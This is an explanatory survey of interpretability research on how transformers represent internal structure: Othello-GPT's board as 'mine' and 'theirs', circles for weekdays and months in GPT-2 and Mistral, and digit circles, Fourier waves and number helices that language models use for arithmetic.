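The attention heads that draw on alternate moves make sense with the new labels. When Black is about to move, a head that draws only on Black's earlier moves collects the squares where the player to move has placed discs, and a head that draws only on White's moves collects the opponent's. Together they give the board as it would be if no discs had been flipped. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their network by the moves they drew on. "Mine" and "theirs" heads made up more than 99 per cent of the total in layers 3 and 4, but only 22 per cent in layer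 7 and 27 per cent in layer 8.

The flips are the hard part. An ordinary program would update the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't carry out as many as 60 updates in sequence. It has to combine all the moves in a few steps, and it does this for every point in the game in parallel.

Nanda and colleagues found a hint of how this might work. A linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed flips and false alarms) of up to 97.1 out of 100. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, as though it had not flipped. The network's predicted moves averaged 0.49 errors against the altered board, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use this information, although the edit was less precise than one using the "mine" direction.

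Some neurons follow rules for flipping discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is crude because it doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4. A correct board would have to come from many such neurons combined.

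Singh and colleagues searched for rules of this kind automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity. The questions covered whether a square was mine, theirs or empty, whether it was the latest move, and whether its disc had just flipped. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of the neurons matched patterns that make a move legal, like the one Nanda had found.

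To test the rules, Singh and colleagues picked a line of discs that makes a certain square legal and switched off the neurons that the trees associated with it. For the 48 squares outside the central block of 16, the probability of the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that line made the square legal, and in 0.8 per cent of positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But even where the chosen line made the square legal, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in only 34.4 per cent of positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

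### Legal moves before a correct board

If the network always computed the board first and used it to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's output matrix to the activations after each layer and found the first layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the 30th move on, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on.

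A player may rarely need to know all 64 squares, but the result was similar when the researchers asked for only 90 per cent of them, or only for those that made the moves legal. Late in the game most of the board is full and the few empty squares are more likely to be legal moves, so a rough rule such as "empty and surrounded by discs" might be enough to find one.

The network still uses the board at this stage. Edits made after the 30th move reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough guess in the early layers and uses the board to correct it later. The probes' accuracy also drops towards the end of the game. It is unclear whether the network relies less on the board because it has other methods, or developed the other methods because it has trouble computing the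 board.

The predictions also get worse. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves and found that it rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is compatible with the error rate of 0.01 per cent that Li and colleagues reported, because they checked only whether the single most likely move was illegal.

The results of Hazineh and colleagues support the same conclusion. They edited one layer at a time, replacing the board after one possible move with the board after a different move. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes there were close to their most accurate.

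A much smaller network, with one layer and one attention head, still chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read "mine" and "theirs" from it about as well as from the first layer of a larger network, but editing its internal representation of the board didn't change its moves in the expected way. Another small network, with four layers and one head, did respond to the edits.

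The single-layer network could hardly have used the board after its only layer, however well a probe could read it there. Only the output step remains at that point, and it is essentially one matrix. Whether C1 is legal depends on a combination of conditions, such as C1 being empty, D2 being theirs and E3 being mine, and one matrix can't compute whether they all hold. The same limit applies to the last layer of the larger network, but not to the layer before it.

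### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games, including T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of synthetic games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. The researchers then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found average similarities between 69 and 97 per cent.

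Their view that this is stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier probes seems doubtful. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still chose illegal moves between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, so whatever they had in common can't have been a reliable model of the board. The study also didn't test the labels "mine" and "theirs". It shows that many architectures can learn to play legally, but not whether they store the board in the same format.

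In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested the labels on new networks and under new rules. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. In another, it removes the enclosed discs from the board. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every variant, so the format doesn't depend on the exact rule for flipping.

They also trained networks on mixtures of two games. These networks used largely the same board code for both games. The directions for ordinary Othello and for the variant with fewer flips had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 means identical). For the variant that removes discs, the similarity to ordinary Othello was only about 0.67, but editing that variant's board with the ordinary Othello directions still worked almost as well as using the variant's own directions.

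In a further test, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03. Rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network had arranged the two boards almost identically but in different parts of the activation space.

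A shared code raises a problem when the same list of moves is legal in both games but leads to different boards. The best prediction is then a weighted mixture of the legal moves on both boards, yet the edits suggest that the network has only one board code. Chawla and colleagues found that the codes for the two games differ mainly on the squares where the two sets of rules are likely to produce different results. Some middle layers also carry a signal for which game is in progress, and by changing it the researchers could switch which rules the network applied to an ambiguous list. When the two games were very different, the network settled on one early instead of continuing to track both boards.

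The most direct evidence against a single coherent board comes from networks trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues describe a result by Vafa and colleagues, who compared different openings that lead to the same position. The championship network could predict a move after one opening but not after another. Human players' habits might explain some of this, since people who choose different openings may also continue differently. But habits don't explain why most games became invalid when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones. The network trained on synthetic games, which Nanda and colleagues studied, didn't have these problems.

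## How were the circles for days and months found?

The right labels for the days of the week were obvious, unlike the labels that revealed Othello-GPT's board. Researchers had already found vectors inside language models that responded to "Monday" or "Tuesday", but they didn't know whether those vectors formed a pattern.

### Earlier circles

Circles had already turned up in small networks that did nothing but arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112. Clocks work the same way: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the vectors that the network had learned for the 113 numbers. Only six frequencies stood out, and the later parts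 of the network used five of them. For each frequency $k$, a number $x$ has the coordinates

$$\big(\cos(w_k x),\ \sin(w_k x)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

which put it on a circle. The network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ by adding their angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, using identities such as

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi.$$

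Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score based on the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which are all largest at the right answer. With a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong ones 0.998, so several circles help separate them. For seven days, one circle would be enough, because the closest wrong answers would score only 0.62.

Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats these circles as established and offers a theory of how training produces them. Circles are obviously useful to a network that only does modular addition, but it was much less clear that a model trained on ordinary text would have them.

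A hint came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learns a separate vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy in its input. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Adam Yedidia, 2023) reports that these vectors form a helix in the small version of the model, with three dimensions accounting for 90 per cent of their variation. A helix looks like a circle from one end. Yedidia points out that a human designer might use a single number for position, which would put all the vectors on a line. Yedidia couldn't explain the helix, and the vectors represent a token's position, not its meaning.

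*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". It showed that a token's vector could be split into one part for its position in a list and another for which list it belongs to. Combining the position of the Roman numeral III with the list of "Monday" gave "Wednesday". The paper also found features shared by numbers with the same last digit, and a linear probe trained to read the last digit of numbers also worked on 94 of 102 other tokens, such as days, months and letters. The models' code for list position was therefore partly periodic, but its period was ten rather than seven or twelve, so it did not make Sunday (item 7) a neighbour of Monday (item 1).

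Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had meanwhile produced dictionary entries for single days. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such dictionaries, describes one entry for GPT-2 as responding to "Monday". When active, it raises the scores of all seven day names, most of all "Monday". Such a dictionary represents the days as separate but related items. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had noticed that entries with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. They speculated that some features might be "feature manifolds" with more than one dimension, but they had no clear example.

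Researchers could read the day from an activation and knew of attention heads that moved it forward by one day, but most of the format was still unknown. They did not know whether Sunday lay next to Monday in the representation, or whether a model could calculate with the arrangement.

### When is a feature really two-dimensional?

Plotting two unrelated features against each other also produces a two-dimensional picture, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule to tell one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features.

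They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a list of $d_f$ numbers to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split it into two parts,

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

that satisfy at least one of two conditions. It is separable if the parts are independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place. If knowing one says nothing about the other, there is no reason to call them a single feature. It is a mixture if the distribution consists of two pieces that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

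$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

Here $\delta(b)$ means $b$ is exactly zero, which happens a fraction $w$ of the time. Dog breed is an example of a mixture if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make it separable or a mixture.

A continuous circle passes both tests. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. No straight line contains more than two of the circle's points, so it has no lower-dimensional piece to split off.

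Seven separate points on a circle are more awkward. A line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the distribution, if all days are equally common, so under the strict definition the week is a mixture. Engels and colleagues use softer versions of both conditions that can handle such cases. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a line:

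$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ \mathbb{P}\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, seven evenly spaced points have a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29. On artificial data, the researchers measured 0.64 for a mixture and 0.18 for an irreducible feature. A promising candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index, but the cutoffs are a matter of judgement.

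They also proposed a new version of the superposition hypothesis, in which features can have more than one dimension. In this multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, an activation is

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature and each matrix $V_i$ gives it a small subspace, nearly orthogonal to all the others. For the weekday, $V_i$ would have two columns that span a plane, and $f_i$ would be a point in that plane. Engels and colleagues proved that a model could still store exponentially many such features. In the number they could guarantee, however, the exponent shrinks with the square of the dimension, so two-dimensional features get about a quarter of the exponent of one-dimensional ones. If that bound is close to the truth, networks have a strong incentive to keep features small.

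### Clustering the dictionary

An SAE looks for single directions, but it breaks circles up in a predictable way. Covering a whole circle with two dictionary entries would require both to be active at most points, which the training penalises. With more entries, each can cover a short stretch of the circle. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten entries on an artificial circle, and the entries spread out around it. A circle should therefore produce a group of entries whose vectors point in related directions.

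For GPT-2, they used the seventh-layer dictionary from Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), which has 24,576 entries. The search had four steps:

1. Compare the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity and sort them into 1,000 clusters.
2. For one cluster at a time, rebuild the activations using only that cluster's entries, and leave out activations where none of them is active.
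3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the rebuilt activations and plot them.
4. Compute both indices for components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and average the results.

The second step makes the circle visible because it removes most of the information about the rest of the text from an activation on the word "Monday".

The researchers inspected plots of about 500 clusters by eye. In three, they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active. Stronger activations lay further from the centre, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

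Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Under another rule for combining the indices, the months fell to 105th. The scores would have helped someone who didn't know what to look for, but that person would still have had to inspect the clusters, because several that scored higher than the days had no shape that the researchers could interpret.

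Jake Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the interesting part of the result is the order. It would not be very surprising if the days had similar vectors or shared a subspace. But under superposition, the angles between features are a side effect of limited space, perhaps adjusted for which features occur together, and this does not explain why Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, not counting rotations and reflections, and almost 20 million ways to arrange twelve months, so the calendar order is very unlikely to be luck, even with a few planes to choose from.

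The search also worked on Mistral 7B, a larger model. Its dictionary had 65,536 entries, too many for the first clustering method, so the researchers linked each entry to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each group that was still connected as a cluster. This method suits circles well. On a flat circle, the vectors for Monday and Thursday point in almost opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.90, but neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, so the links between them connect the whole week.

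In the Mistral circles for days and months, tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" lay between December and January. It's hard to see why a model with only a list of seven days and a list of twelve months would put them there.

### Doing sums with days

A circle in a plot could be a by-product of how people use day names, so Engels and colleagues tested whether models used it to calculate. They wrote 49 prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of a starting day and a number from one to seven, and 144 similar prompts for months. They counted an answer as right if the model scored the correct day or month above all the others.

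| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents days and months in circles but can't do calendar arithmetic, so a model can have these circles without being able to use them for this task. Mistral and Llama 3 (a model from Meta) did little better than guessing when the same problems were written as plain arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

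Of Mistral's 18 mistakes about days, 13 were one day too early, and of its 19 mistakes about months, 17 were one month too early. Counting the starting day or month as the first would produce this error. Llama's mistakes look less like arithmetic. It answered "Tuesday" for every number of days from one to six after Thursday, which is correct only for five days.

### The circular probe

To edit the day, the researchers first needed a map from activations to the circle. They numbered the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and gave day $\alpha$ the target point

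$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

| Day | Angle | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

The circular probe is the matrix $P$ that brings the activations as close as possible to these points:

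$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_j \big\lVert P'\,W h_j - \mathrm{circle}(\alpha_j)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at the day's name in prompt $j$, and $W$ keeps only its first five principal components. This reduces the risk of overfitting, which is high because each activation has thousands of numbers and there are only 49 prompts. If the probe outputs (−0.3, 0.9), for example, that point's angle is about 108 degrees, so the closest day is Wednesday. For months, the formula uses 12 instead of 7.

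As in the example of the seasons, a good fit wouldn't prove that the activations form a circle, since a linear map could also send seven separate directions to these points. Keeping only five components makes this harder but not impossible. The stronger evidence for a circle in these prompts comes from the PCA plots, which show one in the first two components at many layers before any probe is trained, and from the effects of editing the circle.

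### Moving a day around the circle

Take the prompt "Two days from Monday is". To change Monday to Friday, the researchers replaced the point (1, 0) with (−0.90, −0.43). If later layers use the circle, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. They also set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, in case the model kept another copy of the day elsewhere. The edited activation is

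$$h^* = \bar h + W^\top P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - P W \bar h\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation, $\alpha'$ is the new day, and $P^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which turns the two coordinates back into five. (The published formula has $\bar h$ in place of $PW\bar h$. This must be a slip, since it subtracts a vector with thousands of entries from one with two.) The edit uses only the name of the new day and no activation from a prompt about that day.

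The researchers tried all 294 changes of starting day and 1,584 changes of month. They compared the results with those of three other edits: copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new day, copying only its first five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. Copying the whole activation gives a rough upper limit on what any edit at that layer can achieve.

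In the early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, and usually better than copying five components, especially for days. This is strong evidence that the plane holds enough information for the model to compute its answer, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the plane alone, because the edit removed everything else. The effect faded from about layer 15 to 17 because attention had by then copied the day to the prompt's last token.

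These probes learned their circles from labelled prompts, so they might not have found the same circle as the dictionary search. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the edits in the plane they had found without day labels, by clustering Mistral's layer-8 dictionary. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the dictionary's plane reached −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the dictionary's plane was more robust. It still reached −2.32, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect, at 0.03.

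### Angle and radius

The earlier edits had placed the activation only at the seven points for real days. To find out how the rest of the plane affected the model's answer, the researchers placed the activation at each point on a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, from 0 to twice the normal radius. At each point they recorded which day Mistral ranked highest. They concluded that the angle represents the day.

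The map of answers should be divided into wedges if the day is stored as an angle, and into rings if it is stored as a distance from the centre. But wedges don't prove that the model calculates with angles, because later layers could also produce them with seven detectors, one for each day, each with its own direction in the plane. Doubling the distance from the centre would double all seven outputs, so the same day's detector would still have the largest. The sweep is therefore better evidence against a code based on distance than against seven directions that share a plane.

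Mistral's representation of the answer gives some evidence that the model calculates with the circle. The first two principal components of the activations at the last token showed no circle for the answer. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the starting day and the number of days, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each possible value of either, and subtracted the prediction. At layer 25, the remainders formed a clear circle with the possible answers in order.

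This subtraction works because the answer depends on both inputs together. If the starting day is fixed, adding one to seven days goes once around the circle, so the answer's coordinates average to zero. They also average to zero if the number of days is fixed and the starting day varies. A regression that treats the two inputs separately can't explain any of the answer's circle, so subtracting its predictions removes only the variation that hides the circle. Engels and colleagues didn't trace the calculation, but they suggest that the MLP layers may add angles much as the modular-addition networks do.

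### Very early on Monday

The days in the first plots formed seven separate groups, though a representation of time might be expected to include the hours in between. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane in which activations for the day names alone vary most. The "very early" activations were shifted towards the previous day and the "very late" ones towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

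The researchers inferred that the model can place intermediate times where they belong on the circle. They saw this as support for treating the circle as one feature that represents time as a continuous quantity. Points between the days would also lower the mixture index, on which seven isolated points score badly. But this test only recorded where the activations went, not whether the model uses the positions in between, and "late on Monday" might simply activate "Tuesday" a little. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) later returned to the question with sentences that are uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

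### Why so few circles?

Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters from Mistral in addition to the 500 from GPT-2. In Mistral, only the clusters for days and months were clearly interpretable and irreducible. This search gives little support for Mendel's view that such circles were probably the rule rather than the exception.

The researchers say they don't know why they found so few. They may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters, their clustering may have missed features, or there may not be many to find. They regard the evidence for the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis as preliminary because their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical and doesn't depend on what the model does with a feature.

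Another possibility they raise is that most multi-dimensional features have more than two dimensions. The search scored flat slices through each cluster, and a flat slice can hide much of a feature's shape. If a model stored some quantity on a helix, as GPT-2 does with token positions, one slice would show a circle and another a wave.

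## How do language models store numbers, and why did probes for the value fall short?

A language model that correctly adds 5,678 and 1,234 must have exact information about both numbers, but early probes recovered only rough values. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave three models addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. They tried to read each number with a linear regression, which fits a single direction along which a quantity increases. Because the values covered a wide range, the probe predicted their logarithms.

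At every layer, the probe's predictions correlated closely with the true logarithms, but fewer than half came within 1 per cent of the actual number. Both can happen because most of the variation in the logarithms comes from how many digits the numbers have. A probe can explain 99 per cent of the variation in these logarithms and still typically miss the number by a factor of about 1.8.

Probes with a hidden layer did no better, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models store values linearly, or nearly so. When they added the probe's direction to Mistral 7B's activations, the answer went up in as many as 73 per cent of cases. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the result is weak evidence about exact values.

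Another of their experiments pointed to a different format, in which each digit is stored separately. Mistral reads one digit per token, so the researchers could replace the activation at the 6 in 5,678 with one from a run on 9,999. This changed the answer from 6,912 to 7,212, as if the number had become 5,978.

### Mistakes of a single digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make in arithmetic. For example, when a model gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If it stored the total as a length along one direction, a little noise should usually produce an answer close to 833.

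When Llama 3 8B was tested on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected only one digit. The model was also asked which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6 per cent of the time when the units differed, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. If the model stored numbers by size, the hundreds should have been by far the easiest.

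These errors are only a clue to the format, since a faulty procedure can also produce them. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on ten-digit sums, in which wrong digits tend to be off by one because the model mishandles a carry. An off-by-one mistake in the tens digit makes the answer wrong by exactly 10, however the model stores numbers.

### One circle per digit

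Levy and Geva therefore trained a circular probe, like the one for weekdays, for each digit. The digit $d$ has the target point

$$\big(\cos(36^\circ d),\ \sin(36^\circ d)\big),$$

so 0 is at 0 degrees, 1 at 36 degrees, and 9 is next to 0 again. To read a three-digit number, three probes each turn the same activation into a point. Dividing the point's angle by 36 and rounding gives the digit:

| Probe | Point | Angle | Angle ÷ 36 | Digit |
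|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | (−0.42, 0.91) | 115° | 3.19 | 3 |
| Tens | (−0.34, −0.94) | 250° | 6.94 | 7 |
| Units | (−1.00, −0.09) | 185° | 5.14 | 5 |

The number is 375. None of the angles is exact, but an error of less than 18 degrees doesn't matter.

The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so its input does not give each digit separately, as Mistral's does. The Llama probes also worked on the number words from "zero" to "fifty", which were not in their training data, with 69 per cent accuracy at the best layer.

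When the researchers instead placed all 2,000 values on one circle, accuracy was below 1 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair, because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart and the angle has to be 200 times as precise as in base 10. Other small bases are a fairer comparison. In base 9, for example, numbers up to 2,000 also have at most four digits, and the points are 40 degrees apart. But accuracy in bases other than 10 was mostly below 20 per cent. Base 5 did better than most, perhaps because a number's last digit in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit.

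Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found the same contrast when they tried to predict the first digit of Gemma 2 2B's answers to three-digit sums. Linear regression did poorly at every layer. A circular probe, a probe with a hidden layer, and a logistic regression with a separate direction for each digit all reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last layers.

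The value probes fell short because they looked for one direction along which the number grows, not because they were linear, since logistic regression is linear too. A digit circle has no such direction. When the circle is projected onto the line through 0 and 5, for example, 2 and 8 land on the same point. Even on a perfect circle without noise, the best linear regression would typically miss the digit by about 1.7.

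### Flipping a digit

To test whether Llama 3 uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the signs of both coordinates of one digit's point at layer 3. This moves the point 180 degrees around the circle, or five digits, so changing the tens digit of 375 this way should give 325. They counted an answer as close if it missed the target by no more than one step of the edited digit.

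| Flipped digit | Exactly as predicted | Close, including exact |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A comparable edit along the value direction gave the exact result less than 1 per cent of the time, so the circles do affect the answer. But the circle edit failed far more often than it worked, so it is much weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT's board. For the hundreds digit, a random number would count as close roughly a fifth of the time. The researchers also multiplied the reversed coordinates by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, reasoning that this would outweigh any other copies of the number. They suggest that the model may have such copies, or may move some of the information elsewhere before layer 3.

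### Waves with different periods

The circle for the units digit has another description. A number's Fourier features are the coordinates

$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big)$$

for several periods $T$. With $T = 10$, the point goes once around the circle every ten numbers, exactly like the units digit. With $T = 2$, the sine is always zero and the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so this feature only distinguishes even from odd.

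Together, a few rough waves can identify a number exactly. Take 37, and suppose that every angle may be wrong by up to 15 degrees:

1. With period 100, the true angle is 133 degrees. If the network's angle is 140 degrees, the number could be anything from 35 to 43.
2. With period 2, the cosine is near −1, so the number is odd. That leaves 35, 37, 39, 41 and 43.
3. With period 5, the angle is near 144 degrees, so the remainder after division by 5 is 2. Only 37 fits.
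4. With period 10, the angle is near 252 degrees, which confirms that the last digit is 7.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found this division of labour in GPT-2-XL, which they had trained further on addition until it got 99.7 per cent of sums right. They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers, another raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and most gave somewhat higher scores to numbers near 108. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

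They then filtered the long waves out of the MLP outputs. Accuracy fell to 36 per cent, and the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When they instead filtered the short waves out of the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78 per cent and the errors were smaller than 6. One would expect these errors if long waves give the rough size of the answer and short waves give its last digit.

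The digit errors that Levy and Geva noticed also fit this account, because an answer that is wrong by a multiple of 10 has the right short waves but the wrong long ones. Every error that Zhou and colleagues recorded for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was of this kind. In multiplication, Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (even or odd) 93 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent expected by chance. A separate feature with period 2 would explain this, but they didn't look inside the model, and Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such effect.

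The waves are already present in the vectors that models learn for number tokens. A small GPT-2 trained on addition from random weights got 54 per cent of sums right. When it started with the number vectors of an ordinary GPT-2, it got all of them right.

### The number helix

Waves alone would give 5 and 105 the same code if no period were longer than 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a format that also includes the plain size of the number. They model the activation for a number $a$ as

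$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^\top,$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in activation space. With one period, the points would form an ordinary helix that rises along a line as it turns. With four periods, the researchers call it a generalized helix.

The test was to see whether this formula could stand in for the real activation. They ran GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on a sum such as $a' + b$. They replaced the activation at the first number with the formula's version of $a$, and measured how much the score of the answer to $a + b$ rose. For comparison, they used the whole activation, its first nine principal components, the waves without the line, and a polynomial in $a$ with nine terms. The table shows each increase at its best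 layer, as a percentage of the increase from the whole activation:

| Task | Helix | Waves only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a \div 5$, whole part | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $1.5 \times a$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Is $a$ odd? | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

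For addition and subtraction, the helix worked better than the principal components, even though PCA finds the directions that best fit the activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. For division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components worked better, so the activations probably contain something useful that the helix formula leaves out.

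GPT-J seems to add in much the same way as the small modular-addition networks. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these MLPs use the identities for adding angles, but they couldn't isolate that step.

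### Are these the same format?

For the units digit, the digit circle and the period-10 wave are identical. The other digits are less clear, because the circle and the wave give different angles. On a tens-digit circle, all the numbers from 370 to 379 share the angle 252 degrees. On a wave with period 100, the angle increases by 3.6 degrees with each number, from 252 degrees at 370 to about 284 degrees at 379.

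A probe's accuracy can't easily show whether a model stores the tens digit on its own circle or uses a wave that repeats every 100. A circular probe for the tens digit could rotate the wave back by 16.2 degrees, putting every number within 16.2 degrees of its digit's point. Rounding to the nearest digit allows 18 degrees, so with no noise the probe would be perfect even if the model had no tens-digit circle. Checking whether 370 and 379 have the same angle would distinguish the two, since they would match only on a tens-digit circle.

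The helix adds a straight line to the waves, but for addition the line only raised the effect from 82 to 86 per cent of the effect of the whole activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only numbers below 100, and in GPT-J the main linear trend breaks off sharply at 100, so one helix may not cover larger numbers. In all three descriptions, short periods carry the last digit, and a single direction for size is not enough for exact arithmetic.

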